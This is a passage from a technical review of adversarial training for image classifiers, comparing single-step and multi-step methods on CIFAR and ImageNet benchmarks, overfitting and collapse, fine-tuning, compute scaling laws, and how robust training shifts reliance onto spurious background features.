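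The protocol also includes label smoothing and a running average of the weights, which at the benchmark's setting covers roughly the last 2,000 updates, or about five epochs on CIFAR-10. After every epoch, Pan and Yao measure accuracy under PGD-10 on 1,000 or 2,000 held-out images. They keep the highest-scoring checkpoint and test it with AutoAttack. They repeat each run with three random seeds and record training time and peak memory.

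### Results on CIFAR-10

The table lists ten of the 21 methods. The figure after ± is the standard deviation over the three runs.

| Training method | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD with weight averaging | 82.36% | 50.49% ± 0.15 | 7,027 |
| NuAT | 80.98% | 50.10% ± 0.18 | 2,937 |
| LIET | 80.68% | 49.99% ± 0.15 | 2,605 |
| FGSM-RS-CS | 80.54% | 48.64% ± 0.38 | 1,824 |
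| GradAlign | 79.39% | 47.99% ± 0.62 | 5,612 |
| N-FGSM | 78.59% | 47.77% ± 0.41 | 1,941 |
| "Free" training | 75.20% | 44.34% ± 0.17 | 1,979 |
| PGD without weight averaging | 85.35% | 44.33% ± 0.08 | 6,954 |
| FGSM, random start | 77.66% | 43.09% ± 5.33 | 1,902 |
| FGSM | 69.17% | 37.28% ± 0.30 | 1,996 |

LIET, from *Mitigating Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training via Label Information Elimination*, is meant to remove label information from the training perturbations. Before each attack, it randomly adds or subtracts a pattern associated with the image's class, made by attacking a plain grey image. FGSM-RS-CS adds a penalty to random-start FGSM. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2023) noticed in *Fast Adversarial Training with Smooth Convergence* that the loss on attacked images drops sharply when a network collapses, while the loss on clean images changes only slightly. Their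 penalty limits how much both losses change between epochs, and applies only when the loss on clean images moves too far from its average in the previous epoch. NuAT penalises differences between the network's outputs on clean and attacked images, measured over a whole batch.

LIET scored half a point lower than averaged PGD but trained in 37% of the time. Moving from FGSM-RS-CS to LIET added 1.35 points and 13 minutes of training, while moving from LIET to PGD added 0.50 points and 74 minutes. The 0.50-point difference is probably real, since it is about four times its standard error. GradAlign took almost three times as long as N-FGSM and was no more robust, given the spread of the runs.

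Timings that differ by around 10% are best treated as equal. LIET took 2,605 seconds on CIFAR-10 but 2,344 on CIFAR-100, which has the same number and size of images. FGSM-RS-CS finished sooner than plain FGSM, although it does more work per batch.

### CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet

On CIFAR-100, LIET had 26.64% accuracy under AutoAttack, while averaged PGD had 26.90%. LIET again took about a third of the time, but its clean accuracy was 50.47%, seven points below PGD's 57.62%. FGSM-RS-CS had higher clean accuracy than LIET (54.79%) and was nearly as robust (26.20%).

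Tiny-ImageNet, with 200 classes and four times as many pixels per image, gave these results:

| Training method | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Seconds | Peak memory (GB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIET | 44.80% | 19.88% | 11,463 | 4.61 |
| PGD with weight averaging | 48.07% | 19.77% | 28,573 | 4.56 |
| FGSM-PGI | 47.89% | 19.55% | 11,200 | 18.57 |
| N-FGSM | 47.50% | 18.79% | 8,163 | 4.56 |
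| FGSM-RS-CS | 43.63% | 18.74% | 10,000 | 6.64 |
| FGSM-MEP-CS | 49.76% | 18.23% | 10,623 | 21.21 |
| GradAlign | 45.43% | 17.87% | 35,944 | 6.76 |
| "Free" training | 36.06% | 13.51% | 8,293 | 4.57 |
| NuAT | 26.63% | 10.20% | 15,309 | 6.58 |

LIET matched PGD's robustness with 40% of the training time, but lost three points of clean accuracy. N-FGSM took 29% of PGD's training time and was one point less robust, with slightly lower clean accuracy. It was also faster than FGSM-RS-CS and at least as robust, the reverse of their order on CIFAR-10.

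Like FGSM-PGI, FGSM-MEP-CS stores perturbations from earlier in training. It needed more than four times as much memory as PGD. Storing one perturbation for each of Tiny-ImageNet's 100,000 training images takes about 4.9 GB at 32-bit precision. The full ImageNet, with 1.28 million images at 224 × 224 pixels, would need about 770 GB.

Pan and Yao describe the ranking as broadly stable across the datasets, but several methods dropped sharply. NuAT was second on CIFAR-10 and last on both other datasets. GAT, another single-step method, was within 1.4 points of PGD on CIFAR-10 (49.15%) but reached only 11.33% on Tiny-ImageNet.

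NuAT's failure seems to come from its settings. Pan later built a method around the same penalty and found that it collapsed to 11.20% on CIFAR-100 at the penalty strength that worked on CIFAR-10. With that penalty weakened and a second one strengthened, the method reached 27.15%. Good results on one dataset may depend on tuning that someone with a small budget could not repeat on new data. Pan and Yao also helped develop LIET and the FGSM-UAP methods, so they may have known the best settings for those better than for the other methods.

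### Equal epochs are not equal compute

The benchmark fixes the number of epochs, so PGD gets 2.7 times the training time of LIET. Pan and Yao report no run in which the methods get the same time. At about 70 seconds per epoch, PGD could complete 37 epochs in the time LIET takes for 100, and 26 epochs in the time FGSM-RS-CS takes. LIET could run for 270 epochs in the time PGD takes for 100, or use the extra time to train a larger network.

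The table doesn't show how such a comparison would turn out. PGD training shortened to 37 epochs would need its own learning-rate schedule and might lose only a little robustness. In the experiments of Wong and colleagues, PGD-7 reached its 50.69% in 40 epochs, so 100 epochs may be more than PGD needs, and the benchmark may overstate the compute it requires. Single-step training might gain nothing from 170 extra epochs and would have more time to collapse. The benchmark gives firm evidence about which method is most robust after 100 epochs, but weaker evidence about how best to use a fixed number of hours.

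### The value of weight averaging

Weight averaging accounts for the largest difference between two otherwise similar rows. It raised PGD's accuracy under AutoAttack by 6.2 points on CIFAR-10, 5.5 on CIFAR-100 and 2.7 on Tiny-ImageNet, and added about 1% to the CIFAR-10 training time. The gap between averaged PGD and N-FGSM on CIFAR-10 is only 2.7 points. LIET is half a point behind PGD when both use weight averaging, but would appear almost six points ahead if only LIET used it.

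The six-point gain may overstate the effect of averaging. Pan and Yao write that they applied averaging and label smoothing to every method, yet they list PGD with and without averaging, so the two rows may differ in other ways. The unaveraged network scored 46.31% under PGD-50, four points less than Wong and colleagues' PGD-7 network scored under PGD-50 with ten restarts. Still, averaging takes so little compute that it would be worth using even if the gain were much smaller.

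### Collapses that the averages conceal

Weight averaging and checkpoint selection can also rescue runs that collapse. In the training curves that Pan and Yao released, Pan found 11 CIFAR-10 runs with catastrophic overfitting. The averaged weights stayed robust to the end in seven and collapsed 6 to 24 epochs later in the other four. On CIFAR-100, the averaged weights collapsed in all nine failed runs whose timing Pan could determine.

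A small spread between runs does not mean that training was stable, and plain FGSM is the clearest example. Pan trained with it three times under the benchmark's protocol, and training collapsed between epochs 19 and 21 each time. The benchmark still lists it at 37.28% with a standard deviation of only 0.30 points, because each run kept a network from before the collapse.

A collapsed network can also pass the selection, because PGD-10 may miss the collapse. ELLE, which penalises a loss that is not locally linear, had 50.74% accuracy under PGD-10 on CIFAR-10, similar to methods that did not collapse, but 32.46% ± 25.27 under AutoAttack. With three runs, the AutoAttack result is consistent with two networks at about 47% and one at about 3%. If the same network was the outlier under every attack, a similar calculation gives it about 47% under PGD-10 and 37% under PGD-50. Running AutoAttack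 on a few hundred held-out images would have revealed the collapse before the final test.

Reliability thus varies much more between methods than average accuracy does. The standard deviation on CIFAR-10 was 0.08 points for FGSM-PGI and 0.15 for LIET, but 5.33 for random-start FGSM. Someone who can do only one run should prefer a method with a small standard deviation and stable training curves to one with a slightly higher average. Three seeds are too few to estimate how often a method fails.

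The results above are all for one perturbation radius. In 2023 experiments by Zhao and colleagues, random-start FGSM, GradAlign and FGSM-MEP all collapsed on CIFAR-10 when trained at 16/255, although Andriushchenko and Flammarion had found GradAlign stable at that radius. Robustness at 8/255 also carried over poorly to larger perturbations. NuAT and FGSM-MEP networks trained at 8/255 had 53% and 54% accuracy under PGD-50 at 8/255, but 22% and 20% at 16/255.

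### A single-step method that matches PGD

In November 2026, Pan published a method that about equals averaged PGD on CIFAR-10 and exceeds it on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet. It combines the two penalties that Pan had rebalanced for CIFAR-100 with the reset to averaged weights described earlier. Its accuracy under AutoAttack was 50.45% on CIFAR-10, 27.15% on CIFAR-100 and 20.47% on Tiny-ImageNet, compared with 50.49%, 26.90% and 19.77% for averaged PGD. A run took 1.05 hours, compared with about two hours for PGD and 0.7 to 0.8 hours for the strongest of the faster single-step methods.

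Outside CIFAR-10, the lead over PGD is less than a point. Pan chose the penalty strength for each dataset from small sweeps, while the PGD figures come from the benchmark, with no new search for better settings. The 1.05 hours exclude the compute used for the sweeps.

Pan also checked whether different training methods protect the same images. Across 16 healthy networks, largely the same images out of 500 held-out ones withstood AutoAttack, with an average rank correlation of 0.82. Much of this overlap reflects how hard the images are in general, since ranking them by difficulty without an attack gave 0.79. Single-step training does not seem to produce a different kind of robustness from other methods, provided it doesn't collapse.

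### Fine-tuning a robust network

All these runs start from random weights. Someone with little compute can instead download an adversarially trained network and fine-tune it on their own data. Zhao and Bagchi (2025) found in *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?* that plain FGSM, with no random start or penalty, is much more stable in this setting.

They used two transformer image classifiers, Swin-B and ViT-B/16, that others had adversarially trained on ImageNet at 4/255. They fine-tuned both on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Caltech256 (photographs of everyday objects), Stanford Dogs and Oxford Flowers102. They tried four fine-tuning methods. Full fine-tuning updates all the weights, while linear probing updates only the final classification layer. BitFit trains the final layer and the bias terms, which are the constants each layer adds to its output. Adapter trains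 the final layer and small new layers inserted into the model.

The next table gives results for Swin-B on Caltech256 at 8/255, with robust accuracy under PGD-10. The last column gives the largest tested radius at which FGSM fine-tuning did not collapse.

| Weights trained | Robust, PGD-7 | Robust, FGSM | Minutes, PGD-7 | Minutes, FGSM | Largest stable radius, FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 50.24% | 50.13% | 810 | 231 | 8/255 |
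| Final layer | 53.43% | 52.21% | 719 | 140 | 32/255 |
| Biases (BitFit) | 57.42% | 55.50% | 779 | 200 | 16/255 |
| Adapter | 57.78% | 56.86% | 796 | 198 | 12/255 |

Averaged over the five datasets and four ways of fine-tuning, Swin-B's robust accuracy was 0.39 points lower with FGSM training than with PGD training at 4/255, and 1.39 points lower at 8/255. Its clean accuracy was 0.35 and 1.21 points higher, and FGSM training took about a quarter of the time. For ViT-B/16, the loss in robust accuracy at 8/255 was slightly larger, at 1.85 points. Zhao and Bagchi report each run's best PGD-10 accuracy on the test set, which could hide a late collapse, but their Caltech256 training curves show none at these radii. They also ran AutoAttack on 1,000 images each from the dog and flower datasets, and the average gap between FGSM and PGD training was at most 0.5 points.

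The fixes for FGSM developed for training from scratch did not help here. On Caltech256 at 8/255, average robust accuracy was 53.68% with plain FGSM, 53.28% with a random start and 53.68% with GradAlign, which took 51% longer.

Zhao and Bagchi suggest that training fewer weights keeps the network's features from changing enough to cause collapse. The limits in the table fit this idea, with linear probing the most stable and full fine-tuning the least. Their evidence that the robust starting point matters is less direct. They trained a network from scratch on Caltech256 with FGSM at 8/255, and it collapsed, but it was a ResNet-50 because training a transformer from scratch took too much compute. The architecture may explain part of the difference. They did not try FGSM on networks with ordinary pretraining, so the result applies only where a robust network is available. These times do not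 include the robust network's original training.

The timings agree with the unit count from the first section. By that count, PGD-7 takes 3.4 times the compute of FGSM when all weights change, and the measured ratio was 3.5. In linear probing, the weight update needs only a forward pass because the gradient stops at the final layer. Each attack step still takes 2 units because its gradient has to reach the pixels. That gives 3 units for FGSM and 15 for PGD-7, a ratio of 5, and the measured ratio was 5.1. Training fewer weights therefore cuts training time by 39% with a single-step attack but by only 11% with PGD-7.

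Which weights were trained often affected robustness more than which attack was used. On Caltech256, FGSM with Adapter was 6.6 points more robust than PGD with full fine-tuning and took a quarter of the time. On Stanford Dogs, linear probing with FGSM reached 33.37% in 69 minutes, while full fine-tuning with PGD reached 24.48% in 397 minutes. The dog photographs come from ImageNet, so the pretrained features suited them unusually well. On CIFAR-10, full fine-tuning was more robust than linear probing, reaching 57.60% compared with 32.46% when both used FGSM.

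## Dividing a budget among attack steps, training length, model size and data

Compute saved on the attack can go toward longer training, a larger network or more images. Longer training on the same images is the easiest option, but past a certain point it makes the network less robust.

### Longer training on the same images

Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, repeated the 2017 PGD training of Mądry and colleagues on CIFAR-10 and tracked robust accuracy throughout. The learning rate dropped at epochs 100 and 150. Shortly after the first drop, the network's accuracy on test images attacked with PGD-10 reached 56.8%. It then fell to 48.6% by the end of training, while accuracy on attacked training images kept rising. Rice and colleagues named this robust overfitting and found it on every dataset they tried.

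| Dataset | Radius | Best robust accuracy during training | Robust accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% |

Unlike the sudden collapse of single-step training, robust overfitting continues for many epochs, usually lowers robust test accuracy by several points, and leaves the network robust to PGD on its training images. It occurs with both FGSM and PGD training, so extra attack steps do not prevent it. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) reports severe robust overfitting at large perturbation radii but only a mild form at 2/255.

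Overfitting probably distorted early comparisons between single-step and multi-step attacks. The 45.80% robust accuracy published for PGD training in 2017 came from a full-length run of the kind that overfits, and single-step training appeared to match that figure in 2020. Rice and colleagues showed that PGD training with early stopping could reach 57.7% under PGD-20, slightly above the 56.6% published for TRADES on the same network, so much of the apparent progress since 2017 had come from stopping training at a better time.

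Stopping early also saves compute, and it needs only a small held-out set. With 1,000 held-out images, Rice and colleagues picked a checkpoint with 53.1% robust accuracy on a PreAct ResNet-18, 0.2 points below the run's best. Smoother learning-rate schedules still led to overfitting and reached lower peak accuracy. Weight decay, blanking out part of each image and blending pairs of images all ended with lower robust accuracy than early stopping. Only extra data clearly beat early stopping. Adding 500,000 photographs labelled by an ordinary classifier raised the best checkpoint to 59.8%, although accuracy then fluctuated widely from epoch to epoch.

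Weight averaging has since become a standard remedy for robust overfitting. In Pan and Yao's benchmark, it came with a six-point gain for PGD training, even though they already kept the best checkpoint of each run. The average has to stay separate from the weights being trained, since Pan found that constantly pulling the weights towards it, even moderately, ruined the run. Another remedy, adversarial weight perturbation, trains the network to tolerate small harmful changes to its weights. On RobustBench, a public leaderboard of AutoAttack results, a Wide ResNet-34 trained this way without extra data has 56.17% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 53.08% for the same architecture trained with TRADES alone. These remedies have not eliminated the problem, which *Does Order Matter* (2026) still lists among the field's open difficulties.

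### Longer training with generated images

Longer training helps again once there are enough new images. Wu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, trained transformers on CIFAR-10 photographs mixed with 50 million images generated by a diffusion model. They used a ten-step attack, did not stop early and tested the last checkpoint. An epoch in their table is 50,000 images, real or generated. The hours are calculated from the training speeds they report for a large cluster of Google's TPU v4 chips.

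| Network | Epochs | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Approximate hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/2 | 2,000 | 71.31% | 2.6 |
| ViT-B/2 | 6,000 | 72.52% | 7.9 |
| ViT-L/2 (larger) | 2,000 | 72.17% | 8.5 |
| ViT-L/2 (larger) | 10,000 | 74.97% | 42.7 |

With about eight hours of training each, the smaller network, which ran for three times as many epochs, did slightly better than the larger one. Neither showed any sign of robust overfitting in these results, although each real photograph appears about 400 times in 2,000 epochs at the stated mix of 80% generated images.

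Wu and colleagues also varied the mix of real and generated images while holding the network and the number of epochs fixed. After 1,000 epochs, ViT-B/2 had 56.9% accuracy under PGD-40 when trained on real photographs alone and 73.8% when nine-tenths of the images were generated. Both runs used the same training compute, not counting the compute needed to produce the 50 million generated images, which others had already made.

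### Scaling laws for network size and data

Bartoldson and colleagues measured how best to split compute between the network and the data. They trained eight WideResNets, with 6 million to 316 million parameters, on 5 million to 100 million generated images. With rare exceptions, a run used each image only once, so the number of images, D, measures both the amount of data and the length of training. D replaces M × E in the cost formula from the first section.

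The images came in seven grades of quality. Bartoldson and colleagues measured quality by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images and is 0 when they match. The FID was 35.54 for the worst set and 1.65 for the best. For a network with N parameters, one of their formulas for the test loss is

L = 6.69 / N^0.24 + B′ / D^0.23 + E′

with B′ = 9.89 · (1 + FID)^−0.28 and E′ = 0.48 · (1 + FID)^0.16

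L is the TRADES loss. The first term shrinks as the network grows, and the second shrinks as the number of images grows. E′ is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large network and unlimited images of the given quality. Poorer images raise E′ and lower B′, so more of the loss remains at any scale and extra images reduce it less. The formula fits the set with the poorest images badly, and Bartoldson and colleagues used a more complicated formula to cover all seven sets.

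For a network with 79 million parameters, trained on 340 million images with an FID of 1.65, the formula's three terms are 0.085, 0.082 and 0.561, for a total loss of 0.73. The third term, more than three-quarters of the total, would remain no matter how much compute was added. With perfect images (an FID of 0) and the same compute, the formula gives a loss of 0.67.

Bartoldson and colleagues first found the combination of network size (N) and number of images (D) with the lowest loss at each level of compute. On good generated images, with an FID of 1.76, the best network size grew as compute to the power 0.56 and the best number of images as compute to the power 0.43, so ten times the compute would call for a network 3.6 times as large and 2.7 times as many images. On the worst images, the exponents were 0.73 and 0.27, which means a network 5.4 times as large but only 1.9 times as many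 images. For good images, the loss formula gives exponents of 0.48 and 0.52 instead, so the evidence supports growing both at about the same rate but doesn't show which should grow faster.

By this measure, the leading networks had been too large for their training compute. The strongest standard WideResNet at the time had 267 million parameters and 70.69% accuracy under AutoAttack. With the same training compute, Bartoldson and colleagues reached 71.59% with 79 million parameters. A network 3.4 times smaller can process about 3.4 times as many images for the same compute. Higher-quality generated images may account for part of the gain, but when Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks of several sizes on that budget, accuracy fell as size increased.

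According to the formula, a network half the best size needs only about 10% more training compute to reach the same loss, and afterwards takes half as much compute to run.

Their best network, which had 366 million parameters and was trained on 500 million images, reached 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack and 93.68% on clean images. Since compute is roughly proportional to N × D, training it took about seven times as much compute as training the 79-million-parameter network, and its accuracy under AutoAttack was 2.1 points higher.

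This was still the top CIFAR-10 entry on RobustBench in 2026, as *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) also records. The second-ranked entry scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, but an attack adapted to its design lowered that to 73.10%. The top entry is no longer necessarily the best published result, because RobustBench's 98 robust CIFAR-10 models date from 2018 to 2024, according to *VanillaBench* (2026). The list does not include Wu and colleagues' result of 74.97%.

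### The predicted ceiling near 90%

Bartoldson and colleagues convert loss L linearly into robust accuracy, using accuracy ≈ 1.26 − 0.75 · L. With perfect data and unlimited compute, L is 0.48 and accuracy levels off near 90%. With data from their best generator, which has an FID of 1.65, the ceiling is about 84%. They estimate that even with unlimited real data, reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ floating-point operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest processors of 2024.

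They attribute the ceiling to attacked images that no longer fit their labels. Their best network misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 attacked test images. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 tried to classify these. An image counted as valid if two of the four gave the original label or one person gave it with high confidence, and 727 images were invalid. For 39% of the invalid images, the network and most of the people chose the same wrong class, so the attack had apparently changed the image into a recognisable object of that class. Without the 727 images, the network's accuracy rises from 73.71% to 79.49%.

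The estimate that people would classify about 90% of all attacked images correctly is based on the three people's answers and assumes that they would also get right every image the network did. Its match with the predicted ceiling is suggestive, but the two figures measure different things. The ceiling comes from extending a curve far beyond the runs used to fit it, while the human estimate depends on images made to fool one particular network, and attacking a different network would have produced different images. Preliminary results from the same work indicate that training attacks also create mislabelled images, so some of the compute used for a strong training attack may teach the network wrong answers.

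### What a cheaper attack would have to achieve

Bartoldson and colleagues used ten attack steps in every run, so we cannot tell from their scaling laws whether ten is the best number. We can use the laws to estimate roughly how much robustness one could give up in exchange for an attack that uses less compute. With the TRADES loss, a single-step update takes a third of the compute of a ten-step one, so the same budget allows three times as much N × D.

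In the formula, the part of the loss above E′ is proportional to compute to the power −0.12 with the best split, so tripling N × D lowers it by about 12%. This raises robust accuracy by about 1.5 points at the budget of the 79-million-parameter network, and by about 2.6 points at a hundredth of that budget, where more of the loss can still be removed. A single-step attack would give higher robust accuracy overall if switching to it lost fewer points than the tripling gained.

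LIET was half a point behind averaged PGD on CIFAR-10 in Pan and Yao's benchmark, and N-FGSM was 2.7 points behind. If these gaps stayed the same with larger networks and generated images, which is a large assumption, LIET would be the better choice at both budgets, while N-FGSM would roughly break even at the smaller one. The estimate also ignores any difference in stability, and small networks trained on very many images did somewhat worse than the formula predicts.

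Few experiments vary all these quantities together. The preprint *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need* (2023) describes many CIFAR-10 networks that differ in size, loss, number of attack steps and use of generated images. The published version, *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* (Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues, 2024), concludes that extra compute improves adversarial training less than it improves standard training. It also reports that some of the best-performing methods were hard to reproduce exactly, which suggests that they depend on small details of the set-up. For language-model classifiers, *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) finds that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of robustness grows more slowly than pretraining compute.

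### Training on fewer images

Discarding training images can also free compute for a stronger attack or a larger network. When Kaufmann and colleagues dropped a random 60% of the CIFAR-10 images, robust accuracy fell by 11 points. Dropping only 20% still lowered it by five points and saved less than five minutes of a 30-minute run.

Choosing which images to drop by their loss did not help. When Kaufmann and colleagues dropped equal numbers of the easiest and hardest images, 60% in all, accuracy fell to 25.3%, compared with 33.5% for random removal. The easy images, which a network classifies with low loss, were essential for both clean and robust accuracy. Dropping only the hardest images reduced robust accuracy slightly more than random removal did. On MNIST, removing 60% of the images did not reduce accuracy, but the results varied too much between runs to detect small effects.

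Shortening the training run looks like a much better way to save the same amount of compute. Wong and colleagues found that halving FGSM training from 30 epochs to 15 lowered accuracy by only about one point. Their tests and schedule differed from those of Kaufmann and colleagues, but hardly enough to explain the difference between one point and 11. Some filtering methods may do better. RobustBench lists *Data filtering for efficient adversarial training* at 57.30% with a Wide ResNet-34 and no extra data, one of the higher results for that architecture, though the leaderboard doesn't give training times.

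### Weak attacks and small images first

The number of attack steps can change during training. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on ImageNet in two stages, at a radius of 4/255. The long first stage used images of 112 × 112 pixels and one attack step, which kept the compute per epoch low. The short second stage used images of 224 × 224 pixels and three attack steps. In their tests on a ViT-B/16, the stages lasted 200 and 20 epochs.

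The attack in the second stage turned out to matter more:

- With three attack steps in the first stage instead of one, that stage took twice the compute, and robust accuracy under PGD-20 stayed at 52.5%. Clean accuracy fell from 73.0% to 71.8%.
- With one attack step in the second stage instead of three, robust accuracy fell to 50.6% and clean accuracy rose to 75.0%.
- Without a second stage, robust accuracy was 39.3%. Spending the same compute on a longer first stage gave much worse results than adding the second stage.

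Using smaller images saved even more compute than using weaker attacks. Training the first stage at 112 × 112 pixels took a quarter of the compute of training it on full-size images and lowered robust accuracy by 2.0 points. Hiding three-quarters of each full-size image saved just as much compute but lowered robust accuracy by 5.2 to 8.0 points, presumably because a smaller image still shows the whole object. All these results are for a radius of 4/255, where single-step training is less likely to collapse than at 8/255, so the long single-step stage may be riskier at larger radii.

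The first stage can even do without an attack. *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (2023) proposes starting adversarial training from a network already trained on ImageNet in the ordinary way, partly because runs from random weights sometimes fail completely. Figures collected by Wang and colleagues suggest that this saves a lot of compute. ConvNeXt-L, a large convolutional network, started this way and reached 57.7% accuracy under AutoAttack after 128 million attacked images. A version with different first layers and no ordinary training beforehand reached 58.5% after 384 million, using about three times the compute. The comparison leaves out the compute for the ordinary training, but such trained networks are free to download.

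Wang and colleagues used the savings to train larger networks on more data. In the next table, ImageNet-21K contains about 13 million labelled photographs, and LAION-400M and DataComp-1B contain captioned images from the web. Compute is in units of 10¹⁹ floating-point operations.

| Network | Data added to ImageNet | Images processed (billions) | Compute | Accuracy under PGD-20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
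| ViT-B/16 | none | 0.29 | 0.5 | 52.5% |
| ViT-L/16 | none | 0.29 | 1.7 | 54.7% |
| ViT-H/14 | none | 0.29 | 5.7 | 54.9% |
| ViT-L/16 | ImageNet-21K | 0.29 | 1.7 | 56.1% |
| ViT-L/16 | ImageNet-21K | 0.83 | 3.4 | 58.3% |
| ViT-H/14 | ImageNet-21K | 0.83 | 8.1 | 60.5% |
| ViT-L/16 | LAION-400M | 2.60 | 8.8 | 62.2% |
| ViT-H/14 | DataComp-1B | 5.16 | 38.6 | 68.2% |

On ImageNet alone, moving from ViT-L to the larger ViT-H added 0.2 points and more than tripled the compute. Giving ViT-L more varied images added 1.4 points at no extra training compute, and then training it longer, with twice the compute, added another 2.2. At a compute of 8 to 9, the smaller network with more data was 1.7 points ahead of the larger one. This agrees with the CIFAR-10 results, where a larger network helped most when it had enough data.

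Wang and colleagues' largest network, with a billion parameters, reached 71.0% accuracy under AutoAttack on ImageNet, 11.4 points above the previous best. It used about 12 times as much compute as the earlier record. They estimate that using strong attacks on full-size images throughout training would have taken about 20 times more compute than their own run.

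## How attacks on the whole image change what a model relies on

Robust accuracy does not show which parts of an image a model uses. An adversarially trained network may withstand strong attacks and still recognise ships mainly by the water around them. The training attack affects which parts the network relies on because it makes some features less useful than others.

### Useful features and robust features

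Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label:

E[ y · f(x) ] > 0

It is robust if it still correlates with the label after the worst allowed perturbation:

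E[ min over δ in S of y · f(x + δ) ] > 0

Ordinary training uses any useful feature, however fragile. In adversarial training, the attack can reverse a fragile feature's correlation with the label, so relying on that feature raises the loss. Suppose the attack can lower one feature's correlation from 0.6 to 0.4 and another's from 0.4 to −0.5. A classifier that adds the two features gets a total of 1.0 on clean images and −0.1 under attack. Dropping the second feature raises the total under attack to 0.4 but lowers the clean total to 0.6. Adversarial training therefore discards information that helps on clean images, and clean accuracy falls.

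Fragile features can contain a lot of information. Ilyas and colleagues perturbed each CIFAR-10 training image slightly so that an ordinary network would assign it to a different class, which they chose by a fixed rule. They then relabelled the image with that class, so every label looked wrong to a person. A new network trained on these images classified 43.7% of the normal test images correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. The features a person could see would have led the network to the wrong class, so it must have learnt from the perturbations. When the researchers instead chose the new classes at random, accuracy was 63.3%, compared with 95.3% after training on the original images.

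Robustness does not always reduce clean accuracy. Ilyas and colleagues describe data on which a classifier can be both perfectly accurate and perfectly robust, although ordinary training produces one that is accurate but not robust. The loss of clean accuracy depends on how much of the useful information in a dataset is fragile.

### Robust features can be irrelevant

Neither definition refers to what the label means. The grass behind a sheep is a spurious feature, since a sheep on a beach is still a sheep. But small changes to the colour values cannot make a meadow look like a beach, so the grass may remain predictive under attack more reliably than the fine texture of the wool.

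Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi study this with linear regression in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (2022). The target is a weighted sum of core features plus random noise. Spurious features have no weight in that sum but correlate with the core features. All inputs follow a Gaussian distribution. A predictor with weights θ estimates the target, and an attack may change the input by any δ whose ℓp norm is at most ε.

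The worst perturbation increases the absolute error on each input by ε‖θ‖_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. Squaring the new error and averaging over the data gives

adversarial loss = σ² + 1.6 · ε‖θ‖_q · σ + ε²‖θ‖_q²

where σ² is the mean squared error on clean data. The factor 1.6 is twice 0.8, because the mean absolute value of a Gaussian error is about 0.8σ. The attack thus acts as a penalty on the size of the weights, and its norm determines how to measure that size.

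When a spurious feature nearly always equals a core feature, the predictor can make almost the same predictions by giving the core feature a weight of 1 or by giving each feature a weight of 0.5. If the spurious feature is instead scaled up by a factor of three, a weight of 0.17 on it has the same effect as 0.5 did before. The last three columns of the table give ‖θ‖_q for each choice of weights.

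| What the attack limits | What the penalty measures | Core feature only | Even split | Even split, spurious feature at triple scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1: sum of all changes | largest weight | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| ℓ2: overall length of the change | length of the weight vector | 1 | 0.71 | 0.53 |
| ℓ∞: largest single change | sum of absolute weights | 1 | 1 | 0.67 |

Under an ℓ1 or ℓ2 limit, the attacker must divide a fixed total between the features, so spreading the weights across them makes the predictor harder to attack. Under an ℓ∞ limit, the attacker can change every feature by ε at once. The spurious feature then helps only if its scale is larger, because a change of ε disturbs a larger-scale feature less.

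Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi prove the formula for the loss and show that the loss is convex, but they base their conclusions about the three norms on an argument like the one above and on numerical solutions for a model with two core and three spurious features. As ε grew, the spurious features' share of the squared weights rose under ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks. Under ℓ∞ attacks, it rose only when the spurious features had a larger scale. When random noise broke the correlations, predictors trained on all the features did worse than predictors restricted to the core ones.

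In the theoretical model, core and spurious features occupy separate inputs. This is roughly true of an object and its background, but not when the spurious feature is, for example, the object's own colour. By the same reasoning, training with attacks masked to one part of an image should make a model rely more on the rest.

### Swapping the backgrounds

The most direct test is to keep the object and change what is behind it. Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, built a dataset called ImageNet-9 for this purpose, with nine broad classes such as dog, bird and vehicle and 450 test images in each. They cut out the objects and pasted them onto other backgrounds to make several test sets, including these two:

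- MIXED-SAME, where the new background comes from an image of the same class;
- MIXED-RAND, where it comes from an image of a randomly chosen class.

Both sets contain the same traces of cutting and pasting, so the difference in accuracy between them, called the background gap, measures how much a network depends on a background that matches the object. For five ordinary networks trained on ImageNet, the gap was 6 to 14 percentage points.

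Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi measured the gap for twenty adversarially trained ResNet-18s and ResNet-50s on ImageNet. The training attacks were ℓ2 attacks at five radii from 0.25 to 5 and ℓ∞ attacks at five radii from 0.5/255 to 8/255. An ℓ2 radius of 5 allows a root-mean-square change of about 3.3/255 per colour value. All the attacks used PGD with three steps, so the comparison does not show whether the number of steps matters.

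Nine of the ten networks trained with ℓ2 attacks had a larger background gap than the standard networks, but only five of the ten trained with ℓ∞ attacks did. The gaps grew almost steadily with the attack radius. When random backgrounds replaced matching ones, the ResNet-50 trained at an ℓ2 radius of 5 lost 18.9% of its accuracy, while the standard ResNet-50 lost 9.7%.

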